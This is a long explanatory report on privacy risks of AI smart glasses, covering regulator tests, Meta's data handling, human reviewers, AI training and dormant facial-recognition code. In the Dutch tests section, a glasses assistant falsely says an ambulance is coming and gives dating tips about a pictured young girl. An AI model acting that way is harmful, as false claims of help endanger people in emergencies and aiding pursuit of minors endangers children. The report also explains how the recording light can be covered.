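Other countries face the same difficulty. In South Korea, the data protection regulator met Samsung staff in late July to discuss a light or sound that would alert people when the camera on the company's forthcoming glasses is on. Samsung says that covering or damaging the light will stop the camera immediately, but after the AP's tests, it would be sensible to wait for an independent check. In China, ten companies signed a voluntary convention on AI glasses in June, guided by the industry ministry, but the newspaper Science and Technology Daily found products for covering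 the light on sale online for 2 to 10 yuan, about a euro at most. Singapore's government told parliament in May that the same rules apply to filming with any device, and by late October it had not announced a requirement for a recording light.

### What else the Dutch authority found

The AP also found that all the AI features it tested sent data to external servers, mostly outside the EU. Wearers did not learn which AI models processed their data or which companies received it, and those companies may use it to train new models. In one case, the app's privacy statement named Singapore, but the AP saw traffic going to a server in China.

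Several pairs had a serious security weakness that let someone nearby connect to them and take control without the wearer's login details. That person could then take photos and videos or retrieve any that the wearer had not yet moved to the phone. Most of the debate is about wearers recording other people, but this weakness could also let a stranger use the glasses to secretly film the wearer's family or computer screen.

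During the tests, one pair also recorded without the wearer noticing. The light is on the front of the frame, so it is of little help to the wearer. Wearers therefore can't always follow the advice to tell people when they are filming, because they may not know.

In one of the AP's most alarming examples, none of which concern the cameras themselves, a tester staged an emergency and asked the glasses how to resuscitate someone. The glasses replied several times that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had called one. A person who believed this might not call the emergency number, and the patient could die waiting for help.

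In another test, a man showed the glasses an AI-generated picture of a young girl and said he wanted a date with her. The assistant gave him tips. When he stressed that the age difference was rather large, it advised him to ask how old she was. A spokesperson said the testers stopped there because they had seen enough, according to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026). The glasses also made mistakes with medicine leaflets and extreme weather warnings, and ignored safety warnings on toys for young children.

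These answers came from staged situations with only two of the six pairs. They show that dangerous errors can occur, but the AP has not given an error rate, so a wearer can't tell how often the assistant misreads a medicine leaflet. A chatbot on a phone can make the same sort of mistake. Mistakes matter more for people who depend on the descriptions, such as a blind person who may be unable to check the leaflet. The AP says that smart glasses can be valuable for people who have poor sight or difficulty reading, and that the technology has to be reliable for these users.

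### The advice not to buy

For now, the AP advises consumers not to buy smart glasses for general use. It wants makers to ensure that bystanders can clearly see when someone is filming them, and that nobody can easily hide the light while the glasses keep recording. Wearers should know where their data goes, who processes it and why. Makers should also secure the glasses properly and be able to show that they comply with EU law, including the AI Act.

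The AP withheld the brand names because the six pairs were only a sample. There is a case for this, since naming six models could suggest to the public that every other model was safe, and the AP wanted to illustrate the risks of the whole category. A spokesperson also declined to link any result to a price, as KBY Technologies notes, so shoppers can't tell whether the expensive pairs did better.

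The decision has considerable drawbacks, though. Shoppers can't avoid the five pairs that kept recording or choose the one that stopped, and the maker of that one gets no credit for it. People who already own a pair don't know whether a stranger could connect to it. Outside experts can't repeat the tests on the same models, and a manufacturer that thinks the AP made a mistake has no finding to contest. The results are good evidence that glasses with bad lights and missing safeguards are on sale, but they don't help much in judging any particular pair.

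Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, objects to the advice for another reason. Its director, Evelyn Austin, argues that people can get product reviews from the Consumentenbond, and that the AP's job is to protect citizens by enforcing privacy law. The group's *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026) calls for the glasses to come off the market. Austin has a point, since the AP's advice looks mild for risks it regards as "very large and far-reaching".

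But the AP can't do everything Bits of Freedom wants. It can fine companies for processing personal data unlawfully, but a complete ban is up to product safety authorities, according to InternetUA. The AP does not rule out a ban, but says it would have to be legally sound, workable and proportionate, and take account of blind and partially sighted people. Its vice-chair, Monique Verdier, doubts that bans will be enough in the long run. She says prohibiting everything would give some breathing room at first but that society could not keep it up, and she puts more hope in awareness and resilience.

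In the meantime, the AP wants owners and managers of premises to ban the glasses in their house rules. In September it singled out hospitals, courts and religious buildings, where people should be especially able to trust that nobody is secretly filming them. Some places in the United States have already banned the glasses. The hacker conference DEF CON did so without exception in 2026 and reminded people with prescription pairs to pack other eyewear, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026).

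A house rule has an advantage over the recording light because staff can apply it at the door, before anyone starts filming, as long as they recognise the glasses.

### What detection apps can tell a bystander

A phone app might warn people about smart glasses when the frame and the recording light don't give enough warning. Nearby Glasses, an open-source app for Android and iPhone, and Antizuck, a paid app, look for the glasses' Bluetooth signals. These signals can contain the device's name and a number that the Bluetooth standards body has assigned to the manufacturer. Nearby Glasses compares the name and number with a list that includes Meta, Luxottica and Snap, and alerts the user if it finds a match, according to the anoni.net community, which cites the project's documentation.

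The method misses any brand that is not on the list. It can also raise a false alarm, because a company's number identifies the company and not the product, so a virtual reality headset may be mistaken for glasses from the same maker. On an iPhone, the app can't keep scanning in the background, so the user has to leave it open, which few people will do throughout a lunch break. Some Bluetooth devices stop broadcasting once they have connected to a phone, which may be one reason Antizuck detected a pair of Ray-Ban Metas only some of the time.

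Bluetooth passes through bags and crowds, so even a correct alert on a full train may show only that a pair of smart glasses is somewhere in the carriage, not who is wearing it or whether it is in a case. Nearby Glasses, like Antizuck and the similar ZuckOff, also can't detect whether anyone is recording. The recording light has faults, but it is meant to show when someone is recording and who it is.

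When the app detects nothing, the result is even harder to interpret. There may be no smart glasses nearby, the brand may be missing from the app's list, or the phone may not have received the signal. Someone who relaxes because the app has found nothing could be worse off than someone who never installed it.

Such an app is probably most useful to people who control entry to a venue. A sauna receptionist could keep it open on a tablet and, after an alert, ask arriving customers whether any of them is wearing smart glasses. The receptionist would still have to ask what the glasses are for, because the app would give the same alert for a man who wants to film women and a blind customer who uses the camera to find the changing room.

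## Where the recordings go: servers, human reviewers and AI training

A bystander who notices that smart glasses are recording still doesn't know who else will see the picture, which depends mostly on how the wearer is using the camera. An ordinary photo goes to the wearer's phone and may stay there. If the wearer asks the AI assistant about something in view, the phone sends the picture to the manufacturer's servers, where people may look at it and the company may use it to train AI.

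In April 2026, the data protection authority of the German state of Thuringia (TLfDI) described the same two routes in reply to an enquiry about using Meta's glasses in hospital work. According to its *Anfrage zur datenschutzrechtlichen Zulässigkeit von Smart Glasses im Krankenhausdienst* (2026), the phone can store recordings locally or pass them directly to Meta for processing.

The best public evidence on where recordings go concerns Meta, though the Dutch tests of six pairs of glasses suggest that other makers' assistants also rely on remote servers. Much of the evidence on Meta comes from a 53-page report by the Hamburg data protection authority, dated 10 September 2026, which the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) describes in detail.

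### A photo the wearer keeps

When the wearer takes a photo or video, the glasses save it in their memory and later sync it to the phone. According to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*, neither Meta nor its contractors look at these photos and videos, and Meta doesn't train AI on them. Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) reports Meta's assurance that photos and videos stay on the device unless the wearer chooses to share them with Meta or someone else.

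The Hamburg investigators could not check this directly, because the app encrypts most of what it sends to Meta. They could read one stream of diagnostic data, which included the device's model, details of its operating system and an identifier that stays the same over time. The app sent this data each time it synced. It allows Meta to recognise the device but does not reveal what is in a photo.

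If the wearer posts the photo publicly on Facebook or Instagram, Meta can use it to train AI. Since 27 May 2025, Meta has trained AI on the public posts of adult users in the EU who have not objected. The same applies to photos taken with a phone. People in the background have no setting to prevent this, but they can ask the wearer to delete the photo if they know it exists.

### A question put to the assistant

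Suppose the wearer looks at a plant and says, "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" The wake phrase, "Hey Meta", activates the assistant. The microphones record the question, the software determines that a picture is needed, and the camera takes one. The recording and the picture go through the phone to Meta, whose AI system produces an answer that the glasses play through their speakers. The Hamburg investigators found that the app also logs these exchanges, including the time of each step and the text of the answer.

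When Meta began to introduce the feature in early 2024, the camera responded only to a question that began with "look and tell me". According to UploadVR, the assistant has since late 2024 inferred from the question whether it needs to see something, so the wearer no longer has to ask for a picture. In the United States and Canada, a feature called Live AI also lets the wearer hold a continuous conversation with the assistant, which can include video clips.

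Wearers can't turn this processing off, according to The Decoder, a German technology news site. Those who don't want Meta to receive pictures of their surroundings can still use the camera, but they have to stop asking the assistant about what is in view.

Bystanders get even less warning from the recording light when the wearer uses the assistant than when the wearer takes ordinary photos, although the assistant's pictures are the most likely to leave the phone. The Hamburg investigators found that the light on the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses glows only dimly while the wearer uses the assistant. On the second generation, it does not come on at all when the wearer talks to the assistant about the surroundings.

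Meta has said that the light always comes on when the glasses capture images, and UploadVR accepts this. That is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg authority's finding, which deserves more weight because the authority examined the glasses and has no reason to make them look worse than they are. However, a software update could change the light's behaviour at any time.

### Pictures nobody asked for

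The assistant can also start by mistake. UploadVR argues that the change in late 2024 made accidental pictures much more likely, because glasses that falsely detect "Hey Meta" may now use the camera without being told to.

False activations were rare in the Hamburg laboratory. The wake phrase worked almost only when the wearer spoke it, which the investigators attributed to the placement of the five microphones. The few errors came from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis", and the glasses usually detected the error and stopped recording.

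An American wearer has a different story. In a lawsuit described in Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*, he alleges that his glasses recorded several of his conversations although he had not said the trigger words. His claim is unproven, and a laboratory test is better evidence of how the glasses normally behave. But both accounts could be accurate, because rare errors add up across a popular product. If each of the seven million pairs Meta sold in 2025 started by mistake just once a year, that would make about 19,000 accidental activations a day. (Once a year is only an illustration, and not every false start would produce a picture.)

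### What the wearer can delete

Meta's rules on storing voice recordings depend on where the wearer lives. Since April 2025, American owners have been unable to use voice commands without letting Meta store the recordings, Gizchina reports. Meta can keep these recordings for up to a year, and deletes those from accidental activations after 90 days. These periods come from the American rules and may not apply to European wearers.

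In the app that the Hamburg authority examined, the wearer could withdraw consent to the storage of voice recordings, but the switch was several menus down under "Device Settings". The "Data & Privacy" menu offered only an export of the wearer's data. Withdrawing consent affected only new recordings, so Meta kept the earlier ones until the wearer deleted them separately.

Conversations with the assistant were just as awkward to delete. When the investigators tested the app in autumn 2025, they could not delete all the conversations at once. Meta added a "Delete All Chats" function in spring 2026, but it did not remove the wearer's questions from a second record, the "Voice Activity Log", which was in a different menu. A wearer who used the function could easily believe that everything had been deleted.

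The authority treats this as a failure of transparency and control. Meta could fix it, and the new delete function shows that the company does change the app. But even a perfect menu would give control only to the wearer. If a colleague's voice is in the background of a question, the recording is in the wearer's account, and the colleague can't open the log to see or delete it.

### Inside the Hamburg laboratory

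The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) had already included a short chapter on the glasses in its annual report for 2025. For the longer report, its technical staff examined the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer, which Meta released in 2023. It has a 12-megapixel wide-angle camera, five microphones, two speakers and 32 gigabytes of storage.

They paired the glasses with a Google Pixel 7 phone running Android 13, unpacked the Meta AI app and looked through the data it stored. They also intercepted the traffic between the app and Meta's servers, and took the frame apart to reach its memory chip. In March and April 2026, they used Meta's system for access requests to find out what the company had logged.

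Two of these attempts largely failed. The memory chip had no accessible contact points and did not work with standard adapters, so the investigators could not read what the glasses had stored. Most of the network traffic was encrypted, which is good security practice but prevented the regulator from seeing which pictures went to Meta and when. The access requests fill only part of the gap, because they show what Meta hands over to an account holder but can't prove that it holds nothing else.

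The inquiry therefore provides strong evidence about what the glasses and the app do, but much weaker evidence about what happens at Meta's end, because the authority had to rely heavily on what Meta discloses. The authority also examined an older model most closely, although it compared that model's recording light with the second generation's.

#### Empty tables for faces

In the app's storage, the investigators found a database called StellaDatabase. Four of its tables were named "face", "face_group", "face_low_confidence_pair" and "face_to_face_group". A database table is a set of labelled columns that software can fill in or leave empty. The names suggest that the database was designed to work out which pictures show the same person and to store doubtful matches separately.

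All four tables were empty. The investigators concluded that no facial recognition was running when they tested the app, though part of the structure for it was there. The tables show that Meta's developers had gone beyond discussing the idea, but they don't prove that Meta intended to switch the feature on, because software companies often leave unfinished or abandoned features in their apps.

The software did detect faces, which it covered with a masking circle before storing some images locally. This only requires detecting that a face is present, not identifying the person.

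#### Stickers over the light

The investigators also examined the light sensor in Meta's glasses, which is supposed to stop the camera when someone covers the recording light. They defeated it with certain stickers and paints that let enough daylight reach the sensor but blocked the recording light from getting out. They found an easier method for video. The glasses check the light only when recording starts, so a wearer can begin filming, cover the light with a finger and carry on.

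This shows that glasses can have the safeguard their maker advertises and still keep recording with the light covered, a point the Dutch tests left open by withholding the brands. Covering the light may not be necessary, because the investigators found it practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Indoors, it alerted only people who were close to the wearer and looking straight at the frame. The second generation did somewhat better with video because its light switches fully off and on rather than between dim and bright.

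#### What the authority concluded about bystanders

The authority is mainly concerned about the people around the wearer. Distinctive clothes or a name badge can identify a bystander as well as a face can. The wearer can also identify someone outside the picture by discussing them by name with the assistant.

According to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026), the authority concluded that wearers generally may not record people outside their close family and friends, because the glasses don't give those people enough notice to consent. It also found that Meta will usually lack a legal basis for training AI on such recordings. No court has yet confirmed the regulator's conclusions.

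### The reviewers in Nairobi

In late February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, Kenya, were looking at footage from Meta's glasses. The workers described and categorised the contents of images and videos to train Meta's AI systems. According to UploadVR, reviewers also rate the AI assistant's answers for usefulness and accuracy.

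Several workers told the newspapers about clips of people using the toilet, changing clothes, having sex or walking naked out of a bathroom. They said they had also seen bank cards and sensitive documents. "We see everything – from living rooms to naked bodies," one said, in The Decoder's translation.

In one clip, a man had left his glasses recording in a bedroom, and his wife came in and undressed. She was a bystander, but her case differs from those of the women filmed in the street because nothing suggests that her husband wanted others to see the footage. He may well have been as shocked as she was to learn that anyone could see it.

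Meta says it filters the data before people review it, for example by blurring faces and number plates. The workers said the filter sometimes failed. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* says that nobody anonymised the footage, which doesn't fit the workers' account of a filter that failed only sometimes. Even if the blurring always worked, naked bodies would still be visible, and friends could recognise a living room.

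Sama's precautions against leaks included barring reviewers from bringing recording devices to work. The reviewers found the footage distressing, according to The Next Web, but the job paid better than most of the alternatives, and their contracts typically included confidentiality clauses.

The evidence comes mainly from what these workers told journalists. The core of their account is well supported, because several described the same kinds of footage and Meta does not dispute that contractors review some of what people share with its assistant. It is much less clear how often intimate footage turned up, because neither Meta nor Sama has published a count.

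### How the footage reached them

Meta says reviewers see only what wearers share with Meta AI. That would include a picture of a plant, but also one taken in a bathroom because the glasses misheard a word. UploadVR thinks accidental activation is the most likely source of the intimate material.

This explanation fits single pictures better than videos, because an ordinary question sends one image and the workers also described clips. If only Live AI sends video to Meta, as UploadVR's account implies, the clips probably came from the United States or Canada, where that feature was available. The still pictures could have come from anywhere Meta offers the assistant, which has included France, Italy, Ireland and Spain since November 2024. Nobody has established how much of the footage in Nairobi came from Europe.

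Meta told the magazine Fortune that its review of data "works the same way as many other companies". This is partly true, as contractors have also reviewed conversations with Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini. But after a similar scandal in 2019, Apple began to review Siri conversations only if users opted in. Google lets Gemini users opt out, while Meta AI offered no way to refuse human review, according to UploadVR. Recordings from the glasses can also reveal more than a smart speaker's, because they can include video of private moments in places such as the bedroom.

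### What happened after the reports

In early March, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, called the reports "concerning" and wrote to Meta to request information. It stressed that providers must clearly explain which data they collect and how they use it, according to heise online's *Meta Ray-Bans*.

Kenya's regulator went further, confirming on 31 March that it had begun to investigate the glasses, particularly the use of personal data to train Meta's AI. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan campaign group, had petitioned it on 6 March, and more than 150 organisations and individuals backed the call. *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses* (Tongola, 2026) reports that the regulator promised to publish its findings.

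Meta ended its contract with Sama, and on 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice that they would lose their jobs. The contract had supported a large share of the company's workforce in Nairobi, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*.

Meta said Sama did not meet its standards but would not say which ones. Sama replied that it had received no notice of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was punishing the workers for speaking out. The timing makes his suspicion understandable but doesn't prove it. Meta has not responded to the allegation. The Kenyan site Tech-ish pointed out that neither company had said at the time whether the work that ended included the smart glasses.

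Human review did not end with the contract. Another contractor in another city can do the same work, and in September Meta was still telling journalists that it might review what people share with its assistant.

#### The American lawsuits

On 4 March, two buyers, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu, sued Meta and Luxottica in a federal court in San Francisco. They want to represent other buyers too. Meta had advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you", and Bartone and Canu argue they would have paid less, or not bought the glasses, if they had known who might see the footage.

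On 31 August, their lawyers extended the case to people who had never owned the glasses but had appeared in other people's recordings. Their central argument, quoted by Hong (2026) in *‘Feeding the beast’*, is that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to a recording "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data", because Meta never told bystanders about it.

That seems to describe accurately what a bystander knows. Someone who nods when a friend asks to take a picture is agreeing to let the friend have it. *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*, written by lawyers in Law360, treats whether American law gives the bystander a claim as an open question.

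More than 70 wearers have also sued Meta, claiming that the glasses captured intimate or sensitive footage of them and exposed it to paid reviewers abroad, according to MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026). Meta rejects the allegations in the original case and says it will fight them. No court has ruled on whether they are true.

### Training on European footage

Since May 2025, Meta has trained AI on adult EU users' conversations with Meta AI and their public posts, unless they object. The Hamburg authority found that this includes content and voice interactions from the glasses, which Meta calls "Flywheel data". Wearers in the EU have to opt out, although The Next Web describes the sharing as opt-in.

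The default probably matters a great deal. In a 2025 survey of German Meta users, only 7 per cent wanted the company to use their data for AI training. Many of the other 93 per cent have probably never looked for the setting, and a wearer who leaves it unchanged also decides for everyone they record.

Meta also lets people who appear in somebody else's data object to its use. The Hamburg authority found this process considerably more cumbersome than the wearer's own opt-out, and an objection does not apply retroactively. A bystander would have to know that a stranger's glasses had captured them and object before Meta used the picture, which hardly anyone could do in practice.

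Limiting the training to adult users still lets in images of children. For example, a father who asks the assistant about a climbing frame may send Meta a picture of the children on it.

There is a reasonable case for training on real pictures, because an assistant that learns only from tidy, well-lit photographs will do badly with a crumpled medicine leaflet in a dim kitchen. Meta says it reviews data to improve its products, and there is no reason to doubt that this is one of its aims. But it could instead pay people to collect such pictures with the consent of everyone in them. That would cost more and produce less variety, but it would avoid using images of people who don't know they are contributing to the training.

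Training is also harder to undo than storage. Meta can delete a picture from a server, but once it has trained a model on that picture, traces may remain in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, and somebody may occasionally be able to extract them. The Hamburg authority takes this point from a 2024 EDPB opinion. The risk to any one person is probably small for most pictures, since a model is trained on enormous numbers of them and reproduces few.

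Meta has not disclosed how many European pictures it has used in this way, or in which models. It is also unclear whether European wearers who object to training also prevent human reviewers from seeing their pictures. Training and review are separate uses, so if UploadVR is right that nobody can opt out of review, a wearer could switch off training and still have pictures reviewed. Meta could explain this next to the switch in the app.

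## Facial recognition on smart glasses

Facial recognition could identify a stranger in a picture on Meta's servers, even if neither the wearer nor anyone at Meta knows the person's name. Meta does not offer this feature to owners of its glasses, but by early 2026 it had put much of the necessary software into the phone app. It removed the software in June, a day after journalists wrote about it.

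### How a face becomes a name

The software first finds a face in the picture, then crops the face and turns it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. These steps do not reveal who the person is. Many cameras detect faces just to focus on them.

A neural network then converts the cropped face into a template, a list of numbers that works rather like a fingerprint. Meta's templates had 2,048 numbers, according to a security researcher's analysis of the app, *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (Buchodi, 2026). No single number represents a simple feature such as the width of a nose. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

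To compare two templates, the software treats each as an arrow in a space with 2,048 dimensions and measures the angle between them. Meta's software scaled every arrow to length 1, so for templates *a* and *b* the calculation is short:

$$\cos\theta = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_{2048}b_{2048}$$

A result near 1 means the faces are very similar, and a result near 0 means they have little in common. The developers choose a threshold above which the software declares a match. If the threshold is too low, the software gives strangers the wrong names, and if it is too high, the software fails to recognize people whose templates are stored. After a match, the software looks up the name stored with the template and gives it to the wearer as a message on the phone or perhaps a voice in the ear.

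False matches become more likely as the database grows. At a hypothetical rate of one false match per million comparisons, software with 300 of the wearer's friends in its database would mistake about one stranger in 3,300 for a friend. With 100 million people in the database, every stranger would have about 100 false matches, and a wearer could easily accuse or follow the wrong person.

The database could hold many faces even if it is stored on the phone. Each of Meta's templates took up 8,192 bytes, so a million would need only about eight gigabytes.

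### What a separate app can do

The maker of the glasses has to supply the camera and a way to get pictures onto a phone or computer. Other companies can supply everything else. The three models Buchodi found in Meta's app are based on published designs that anyone can download, and some websites already run large databases of faces.

In 2024, two Harvard students used Ray-Ban Metas with PimEyes, a commercial facial recognition tool, to identify strangers on the Boston subway. Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* report that revealed Meta's plans, mentions their viral video. Meta responded at the time by noting that the glasses have a recording light, but the light doesn't show people that somebody is looking up their names.

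In July 2026, a Finnish security expert similarly warned that people can download apps for smart glasses that find personal data about whoever they film (Viitanen, Laakkonen and Perälä, 2026, *Älylasit mahdollistavat huomaamattoman kuvaamisen*). So even if Meta promised not to offer facial recognition, its glasses might still be used for it.

Still, the maker's decision matters. Someone who uses a separate service has to find it, perhaps pay for it, and send it a picture, while a built-in feature could check every face that comes into view without any effort from the wearer. Unlike a small app developer, Meta also has billions of accounts in which people have linked their names to their photos.

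### From being filmed to being identified

Most people on a train are anonymous to one another. A passenger could in theory identify the others, but it would take time and some skill, so hardly anyone tries. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) calls this the "practical anonymity we all rely on".

The man who filmed the London shop worker had to ask for her phone number, which she could refuse to give. With facial recognition, he might have learned her name before speaking to her, and from it perhaps where she worked or lived, without giving her a chance to refuse. The search itself could harm her even if he never published or kept a video. It would take a few seconds and leave nothing for her to find, report or have deleted.

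Someone could also run facial recognition on an old video of a crowd, so people who were anonymous when a wearer filmed them may be identified years later.

The EDPB says that using smart glasses with facial or voice recognition poses a high risk to rights and freedoms in public spaces and raises "unprecedented questions regarding societal choices". Soares reports that the five EU governments that cited new forms of gender violence also listed facial recognition among the risks.

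### What Meta planned and built

Meta used facial recognition on Facebook to suggest whom to tag in photos until it shut the system down in 2021. The company paid about $2 billion to settle lawsuits in Illinois and Texas over collecting users' facial data without permission. It also considered the technology for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea because of technical problems and ethical concerns.

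On 13 February 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add facial recognition to its glasses, possibly that year. Four people involved with the plans had described them to the newspaper. The feature, called "Name Tag" inside the company, would let the wearer identify people and get information about them through the AI assistant.

Meta was still deciding whom the glasses should recognise. The options included people the wearer was already connected to on a Meta platform and strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram. Two of the newspaper's sources said the feature would not let wearers look up just anyone. But many people have public Instagram accounts, so including strangers would come fairly close to allowing this for much of the population, especially the young.

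An internal Meta memo from May 2025 proposed launching the feature in a "dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups likely to attack the company would be busy with other matters. It also acknowledged "safety and privacy risks" and described a plan, which Meta did not carry out, to offer the feature first to people at a conference for the blind. Meta said publicly that it was still considering its options and would take a thoughtful approach before releasing anything. In another statement, which the security company Kaspersky quotes in *Meta vs. privacy*, Meta said that its competitors offered this kind of product and it did not.

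Meta was also working on "super sensing" glasses, whose cameras and sensors would run continuously to keep a record of the wearer's day. Facial recognition would be a central feature, used for example to remind the wearer of a task when they met a colleague. One person involved said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had questioned whether these glasses should keep the recording light on or use another signal.

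#### The American letters

The report quickly drew opposition in the United States. The same day, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked federal and state regulators to block the plan (EPIC, 2026), and three senators later wrote to Meta for information. On 31 March, 64 organisations published a joint letter. *Meta Rayban Letter* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) argues that facial recognition would help stalkers, blackmailers and authoritarian governments, and would harm people who had never used a Meta product. In April, more than 70 organisations, led by the ACLU, signed a second letter, which according to EPIC calls the plan "a red line society must not cross".

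European critics use many of the same arguments, especially that the product affects people who never chose to use it. But the letters were written before anyone outside Meta had seen the software, and their arguments are based on what such a feature would allow. Evidence that Meta had built one came two months later.

#### The code in the app

On 4 June, the magazine WIRED reported that software for the feature was in the Meta AI app, which was on more than 50 million phones. Much of it had been there since January, a month before the *New York Times* report, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, said it had examined the app and confirmed that the code was there.

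Buchodi also ran the software, putting one template into the app's database and giving the app a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault. The app found the face, converted it into a template, searched the database and showed the message "Recognized Michel Foucault". When the database was empty, the app showed no message but saved the cropped face and its template in a folder called "NameTagsPending", where they remained after the phone restarted.

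The folder's name suggests that the app was keeping unknown faces until someone could identify them, and Buchodi says so too. The researcher had to start the process by hand, however, and the feature didn't appear on an ordinary account. Meta's servers could probably have sent names to the phone, since the database belonged to a system for synchronising data between devices, but Buchodi did not see them send any.

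EFF's description of the code as "present and active" therefore goes a little beyond what Buchodi could show. EFF also refers to "always-on" glasses, although the wearer has to activate the current models before they take a picture. These fairly small exaggerations don't affect the main finding that Meta had assembled working facial recognition and distributed it to millions of phones.

#### Meta's answers

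Before WIRED published its article, Andy Stone, Meta's head of communications, said "the feature does not exist". He later complained that readers had to reach the fourth paragraph to learn that the feature was not enabled. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the reporting "incredibly misleading". In a statement quoted by Futurism, Meta said it had shipped nothing to consumers, had made no final decision and was "not building a central face database".

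Customers who bought the glasses in May could not use them to identify people, so Stone is right if "feature" means something customers can use. But the software can recognise Foucault, so "does not exist" is a poor description of it, and the public would have been left with a false impression if researchers had not been able to look inside the app.

Meta removed nearly all of the code on 5 June, including the three models and the folder for unknown faces. It did not tell WIRED why it removed the code, or whether it had planned to do so before the article. It also declined to say whether it had already created a database of face profiles or would ever send the data of unrecognised people to its servers. According to EFF, Meta would not say whether the feature would return.

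The Hamburg data protection authority, which had found only empty face tables in the app, noted in September that a recognition feature had briefly existed, according to *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026). Much of the code was in the app from January to June, which is longer than "briefly" suggests.

Bosworth confirmed in a July interview that Meta was considering facial recognition. Social Media Today sees this as proof that the June denials were untrue, though Meta had said in June that it was exploring the idea. OECD's *Meta Patents AI-Driven Smart Glasses with Facial Recognition, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) covers a Meta patent, reported in August, on glasses that identify people and actions and make video clips automatically. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent adds little evidence of what Meta plans to sell.

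A lawsuit reported in September accuses Meta of extracting biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photos for its smart glasses' facial recognition system (Kimery, 2026, *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*). If the allegation is true, the system already uses data from people who have never been near a pair of smart glasses. Meta has not announced a launch date for the system.

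### A stranger on the train

Suppose a man on a train photographs the woman opposite with his smart glasses. He sends the picture to a face search service, which finds her photo on her employer's website, and he reads her name and job before the next stop.

#### Biometric data under the GDPR

The photo is personal data from the start, but only the template made from it is biometric data. The GDPR defines biometric data as data that comes from technical processing of a person's physical features or behaviour and allows or confirms their unique identification.

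Biometric data used to identify someone is one of the GDPR's "special categories", along with data about health, religion and sexual orientation. The GDPR forbids using it unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The search service can't rely on a legitimate interest in running its business. It would normally need the woman's explicit consent, but she doesn't know the search is happening.

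The service probably could not rely on the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The woman, or more likely her employer, published a photograph, not a template, and she did not invite strangers to identify her on trains. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million over a database of faces it had collected from the internet. Clearview said that EU law did not apply to it, which shows how hard it can be to enforce such a decision against a company abroad.

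The GDPR's household exemption may cover the man if his search was purely personal, but it does not cover the service. He would lose the exemption if he posted the encounter on a dating-advice channel.

The case is harder if no service is involved and the glasses come with recognition software that runs entirely on the man's phone, using templates he has saved himself. The man may be exempt from the GDPR, and the maker could say that it only sold him a tool and never sees the data. The EDPB says the GDPR still applies to controllers that provide the means for household activities, but a company is only a controller if it helps decide why and how the data is used. A company that chose what the software looks for and how long it keeps unknown faces would have trouble arguing that it is not a controller. No court has settled this question for smart glasses.

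#### What the AI Act prohibits

A Commission spokesperson said in July 2026 that the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, "prohibits real-time biometric identification in public spaces", with strictly limited exceptions. Magenta (2026) quotes the remark in an article about a dispute with Italy. Taken on its own, the spokesperson's statement would suggest that the man on the train had broken the Act.

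A private passenger who uses smart glasses to identify other passengers almost certainly hasn't broken the AI Act's ban on real-time remote biometric identification. The ban, in Article 5, covers the use of such systems for law enforcement. Its exceptions also concern police work, such as preventing an imminent terrorist attack or finding the perpetrators of certain serious crimes. A police officer who scanned the passengers in the same way would need to fit one of these exceptions.

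A second prohibition in Article 5 could also affect the search service. It bans selling or using AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies to companies as well as the police. It may not stop a company from using photos that people uploaded to its own platform, because the company could argue that this isn't scraping. That could matter for Meta, which owns Instagram. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

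The Act also lists "high-risk" systems, which companies may sell if they assess the risks, document how the system works and provide for human oversight. Remote biometric identification is on the list. Glasses that name strangers would probably qualify, because they identify people at a distance without their involvement. It is less clear whether glasses that recognise only the wearer's friends would qualify. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

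Most of these duties would fall on the maker. The AI Act exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users, so even if the Act fully applied, it would do little about the man on the train. National criminal law might apply if he went on to stalk or harass the woman.

#### Virkkunen's warning

When Virkkunen met EU ministers in the week of 30 November, she warned specifically against facial recognition on smart glasses, according to a Rapporteur report that Soares cites. The warning was political and did not change any rules. Her confidence in the existing law is reasonable for a company that runs a large face database on its servers, but much less convincing for a private wearer with a database on his phone, who may fall outside both the GDPR and the AI Act.

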